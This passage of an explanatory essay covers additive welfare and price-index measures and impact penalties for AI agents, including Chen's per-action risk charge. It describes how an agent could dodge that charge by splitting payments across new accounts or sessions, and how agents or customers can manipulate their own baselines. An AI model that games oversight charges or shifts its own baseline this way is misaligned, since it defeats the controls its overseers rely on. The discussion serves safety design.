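| EV | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Average of the two | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Money-metric utility at fixed prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The same conflict in price statistics

Statisticians face a similar problem when they reduce thousands of prices to one figure for inflation, or thousands of quantities to one figure for growth. These figures are ratios, so the conditions use multiplication instead of addition. *Time reversal* requires the index from period 2 back to period 1 to be one divided by the index from 1 to 2. The Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson proposed this test in 1896, and so many formulas failed it that he wanted to abandon index numbers. *Circularity*, or transitivity, requires the index from period 1 to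 2 multiplied by the index from 2 to 3 to equal the index from 1 to 3. Taking logarithms turns this condition into additivity, so the same proof shows that a circular index must be a ratio of two levels.

A Laspeyres quantity index values both baskets at the old prices, and a Paasche index values both at the new ones. The Fisher index is the square root of their product. According to Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, the Fisher index passes all eight standard tests he lists for comparing two periods except transitivity. It also passes a dozen other tests.

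Our household illustrates this failure. It buys 70 units of good 1 and 30 of good 2 in the status quo, 120 and 40 under plan A, and 70 and 120 under plan B.

| | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo to plan A | 1.600 | 1.538 | 1.569 |
| Status quo to plan B | 1.900 | 1.290 | 1.566 |
| Plan A to plan B | 1.550 | 0.769 | 1.092 |

By the Fisher index, consumption rises by 56.9 percent from the status quo to plan A and by 56.6 percent from the status quo to plan B, yet it also rises by 9.2 percent from plan A to plan B. If the household goes from the status quo to plan A, then to plan B, and back to the status quo, the three indexes multiply to 1.094, so the statistics would show 9.4 percent growth even though the household is buying what it bought at the start.

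A better formula can't fix everything. *An impossibility result* reports a theorem that Bert Balk published in 1995, by which no price index can pass all three of these tests:

- **Identity:** if no price changes, the index is 1.
- **Circularity:** the indexes multiply along a chain.
- **Product test:** the price index and a suitable quantity index together account for the whole change in spending.

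Circularity and identity together make the price index a ratio of two price levels that depend only on prices. If the quantity index must also equal 1 when no quantity changes, the cost of every unchanged basket has to change by that same ratio. Suppose both goods cost 1 and the price of good 1 doubles. A basket with one unit of each good then costs 50 percent more, while a basket with three units of good 1 and one of good 2 costs 75 percent more, so no single ratio fits both baskets and the conditions cannot all hold.

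Conflicts like this don't come from one bad condition. *Fisher's Tests Revisited* (Eichhorn, 1976) weakened the tests that Irving Fisher had proposed for index numbers and showed that the full set was still inconsistent, although dropping any one test made the rest compatible. *Consistency of Fisher's Tests* (Swamy, 1965) had already concluded that index number theory lacked a consistent set of rules for choosing an index, and that at least two standard rules conflicted with economic theory.

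We can restore transitivity by comparing a whole set of situations at once. In one method that Diewert describes, we value each basket at every list of prices in the set and take the geometric mean. This gives consumption levels of 79.6 for the status quo, 127.7 for plan A and 143.3 for plan B. Plan A is now 60 percent above the status quo and plan B is 80 percent above it, and all comparisons are consistent. But if we remove plan B from the set, the figure for plan A falls back to 56.9 percent. The measured effect of plan A therefore depends on whether the set includes plan B, even if nobody adopts plan B.

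Statistical offices face this problem whenever data for a new period arrive, because they often can't revise figures they have already published. *An impossibility result* concludes that the right tests depend on what the index is used for. The main official guide to the theory is the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), published jointly by six international bodies.

### What an additive ranking leaves out

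Additivity tells us that there must be a value function, but not which one. Chambers and Hayashi ask what it could be for a society whose planners have only aggregate data. They need one new concept. For any outcome, the *Scitovsky set* contains every total stock of goods that someone could divide up so that each person is at least as well off as in that outcome. Their rule for ranking outcomes has to satisfy five axioms:

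- **Weak order:** the rule compares every pair of outcomes and never ranks them in a circle.
- **Pareto:** if everyone finds one outcome at least as good as another, so does the rule, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the rule ranks it higher.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate societies each favor a change, the rule favors both changes together when we treat the societies as one.
- **Aggregate independence:** the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the total goods in each and on their Scitovsky sets.
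- **Continuity:** the ranking doesn't jump when people's consumption changes by a tiny amount.

Chambers and Hayashi prove that a rule satisfies all five if and only if it ranks outcomes by

$$W(x)=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_i m_i(p,x_i)\Big],$$

where $m_i(p,x_i)$ is the least money person $i$ would need at prices $p$ to be as well off as with the basket $x_i$. The average is over some probability distribution of reference prices. Using one fixed list of prices, as in money-metric utility, is the special case where that list has a probability of 1.

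The proof first shows that aggregate independence and Pareto leave only the Scitovsky sets to rank. The amounts of money society would need at every possible list of prices determine the set. Reinforcement then requires the rule to add up these amounts with fixed weights, and Pareto prevents the weights from being negative. Such weights amount to a probability distribution over prices. The axioms don't determine which distribution to use, so the dispute over reference prices remains.

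The rule is also insensitive to distribution. Suppose there is only one good, and two people have 12 units each. If one had 23 units and the other had 1, the sum would still be 24, so the rule ranks the two outcomes equally. The formula cannot distinguish them because they have the same Scitovsky set, which consists of every stock of 24 units or more. If the richer person had half a unit more, the unequal outcome would rank higher.

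Chambers and Hayashi say that two of their axioms make the measure ignore inequality. Aggregate independence discards the information about who has what, and reinforcement makes it hard to judge one person's share in light of another's. They regard this as unavoidable when only aggregate data are available. A planner with data on individuals could instead add up the square roots of their money-metric utilities, which would give the equal division a score of 6.9 and the unequal one 5.8. This sum is still a value function, so effects measured with it are still additive, but the planner has to decide how much inequality matters.

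Planners can't avoid the problem by using gross national product. Chambers and Hayashi, citing Paul Samuelson, note that any welfare indicator based only on prices and quantities will sometimes go against a preference that everyone shares.

### A charge that splitting doesn't lower

Additivity is useful in practice when an AI agent pays for each action. If several small actions cost less in total than one large action with the same result, the agent has a reason to split large actions into small ones. Hao-Hsuan Chen addresses this in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, which proposes insuring agents one action at a time.

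The contract assigns a *safe default* to every action that has consequences outside the agent. The default keeps the action's intention but commits nobody to anything. Instead of sending an email, the agent saves a draft; instead of making a trade, it simulates one; and instead of deleting a database table, it records the proposed deletion. The contract fixes these defaults in advance because an operator who could choose them afterward would pick the ones that made the charge smallest.

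The charge for action $a$ with safe default $a^0$ is

$$c(a)=\rho(L_a)-\rho(L_{a^0}),$$

where $L$ is the eventual loss and $\rho$ is a measure of its risk. If the result is negative, the agent pays nothing, but it doesn't receive a subsidy either. Both predictions assume that the agent follows the same *continuation policy* afterward.

This policy can be more realistic than the inaction rollouts in earlier penalties. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* objects that in those rollouts an agent can jump but can't prepare to land, and suggests using the agent's current policy instead. With a sensible continuation policy, a car that sets off toward a red light would receive only a small penalty, because it is predicted to stop. If it then ran the light, it would be penalized for that action, provided the contract made braking the default.

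To prevent splitting, Chen groups actions within an *underwriting boundary*, for example all payments by one company in one currency over a rolling period. Let $\mathcal{X}_t$ be the total exposure so far, such as the amount of money the agent has paid out. An action that raises it to $\mathcal{X}_{t+1}$ costs $\Phi(\mathcal{X}_{t+1})-\Phi(\mathcal{X}_t)$, where $\Phi$ never falls as exposure rises. Adding up the charges for $T$ actions gives

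$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{X}_{t+1})-\Phi(\mathcal{X}_t)\big]=\Phi(\mathcal{X}_T)-\Phi(\mathcal{X}_0).$$

The total depends only on the first and last levels of exposure. This is the additive formula again, with $\Phi$ as a judgment of how bad each level is. As an illustration, let $\Phi(\mathcal{X})=\mathcal{X}^2/100$ and suppose an agent pays out 100:

| How the agent pays | Total charge |
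|---|---|
| One payment of 100 | 100 |
| Ten payments of 10 inside one boundary | 100 |
| Ten payments of 10, each in a new boundary | 10 |

Inside the boundary, the first of 10 payments adds 1 to the penalty and the last adds 19. If an agent could open a new account or session for each payment, each one would add only 1.

The sum is the same whatever $\Phi$ measures, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the agent is penalized for the risk it creates. To get that guarantee, Chen assumes that the probabilities of later losses depend only on total exposure and some outside information that the agent can't reset, so the order of the agent's past actions has no other effect.

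The order of an agent's operations can change how much damage it does. An agent that copies a database and then deletes the original leaves a way to restore it. An agent that deletes the original first saves only an empty file. If exposure is a count of operations, both agents incur the same charge, though the second does far more damage. The outside information would have to record which operation came first. Chen says that simply drawn boundaries fail this requirement by default, and lists remedies such as combining accounts under common control and forbidding operators to relabel equivalent actions.

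The no-splitting theorem is about the charge $\Phi$, whereas the comparison with a safe default gives the charge $c$. The two agree only if someone calibrates $\Phi$ to match the risk, and Chen leaves that calibration to a companion paper.

In Chen's method, the agent starts with a budget, and a gate blocks any action whose estimated charge exceeds what is left. Chen proves that if every estimate is at least as high as the true charge with probability $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability the total of the true charges never exceeds the budget. Chen doesn't claim that the charges make an agent safer overall. The agent may refuse a task if no safer way to do it exists, and charges on one kind of risk can push it toward another.

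### Baselines that people move

Electricity markets show why it matters to fix a default in advance. Under *demand response*, grid operators pay large customers to use less power at busy times. Nobody can observe what a customer would otherwise have used, so the operator estimates it from the customer's recent use, which the customer controls.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, that joined such a program in 2007. The mill normally generated much of its own electricity. According to the commission, the mill ran its generators below their usual level while the program was setting its baseline, and bought more power from the grid. It then returned the generators to their usual level and collected payments for the apparent reduction. In 2013 the mill's owner agreed to pay a $10 million penalty.

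Suppose a factory normally buys 10 units of power a day at a price of 1 per unit, and the operator pays it 1 for each unit it uses below its baseline. The factory buys 20 units a day for the five days that set its baseline, which costs an extra 50. It then returns to 10 units a day and receives 10 a day. After 100 days of payments it is 950 ahead, although it never used less power than normal.

Updating the baseline with recent use would soon end the payments, but it would also punish customers who really had cut back, since their lower use would become the new baseline. An operator can protect them by leaving out days on which a customer claims a reduction. But a customer who claims a reduction every day keeps the inflated baseline. The operator could instead use records from before the customer knew about the program, although these become a less accurate guide to current use as the business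 changes.

Governments also need baselines to estimate what a new regulation would do. The main US guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 from 2003, defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule. It recommends trying several baselines if the choice would make a large difference. The office issued a revised version in 2023, but an executive order in January 2025 required it to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

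The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's *Green Book* compares options with business as usual, in which current arrangements continue even if that would be unacceptable. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* uses a forecast that assumes no change in policy but includes the effects of measures already adopted.

All three recommend some version of inaction as the baseline, rather than the starting state. A rule to reduce pollution therefore gets no credit for a decline that was already under way. The *Green Book* also doesn't assume that the baseline is safe or desirable, and neither does Krakovna for AI agents. But the department that wants a rule often prepares the forecast of what would happen without it, so the department has some control over the baseline. Trying several baselines, as Circular A-4 recommends, makes that control easier to notice.

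### How the baselines for AI agents compare

Researchers have suggested ways to ease some of the conflicts for AI agents. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner proposed training a simple policy to represent what normally happens, and using that policy instead of inaction at each step. This might help when doing nothing would cause a crash. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* proposes comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two single predictions, so that random disturbances affect both sides equally. It also suggests using a causal diagram to distinguish the results of a task, which the agent should leave alone, from the means of completing it. The paper reports no known concrete penalty based on probabilities, and the diagram works only for tasks with a definite goal.

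The table compares the three older baselines with Chen's safe default. Its entries are for the case where penalties are never negative and stepwise inaction uses rollouts to predict later effects.

| | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction | Safe default fixed by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes for the charge based on exposure |
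| No reward for interference | Fails if the world changes by itself | Passes if chance events match in both worlds | Passes | Passes, since the default costs nothing |
| Delayed effects counted | Passes once they happen | Passes | Counted in advance, with no credit for preventing them | Passes if the continuation policy is realistic |
| Computable from the present state | Passes | Fails, since it depends on the time elapsed | Passes, given a model of inaction | Passes if the state includes total exposure |
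| Time-consistency | Fails with attainable utility | Fails with attainable utility | Fails with attainable utility | Proved for the risk measure, not for the agent's choices |
| No control over the baseline | Passes once the agent is on | Passes once the agent is on | Fails, since each action shifts the next baseline | Passes within one boundary |
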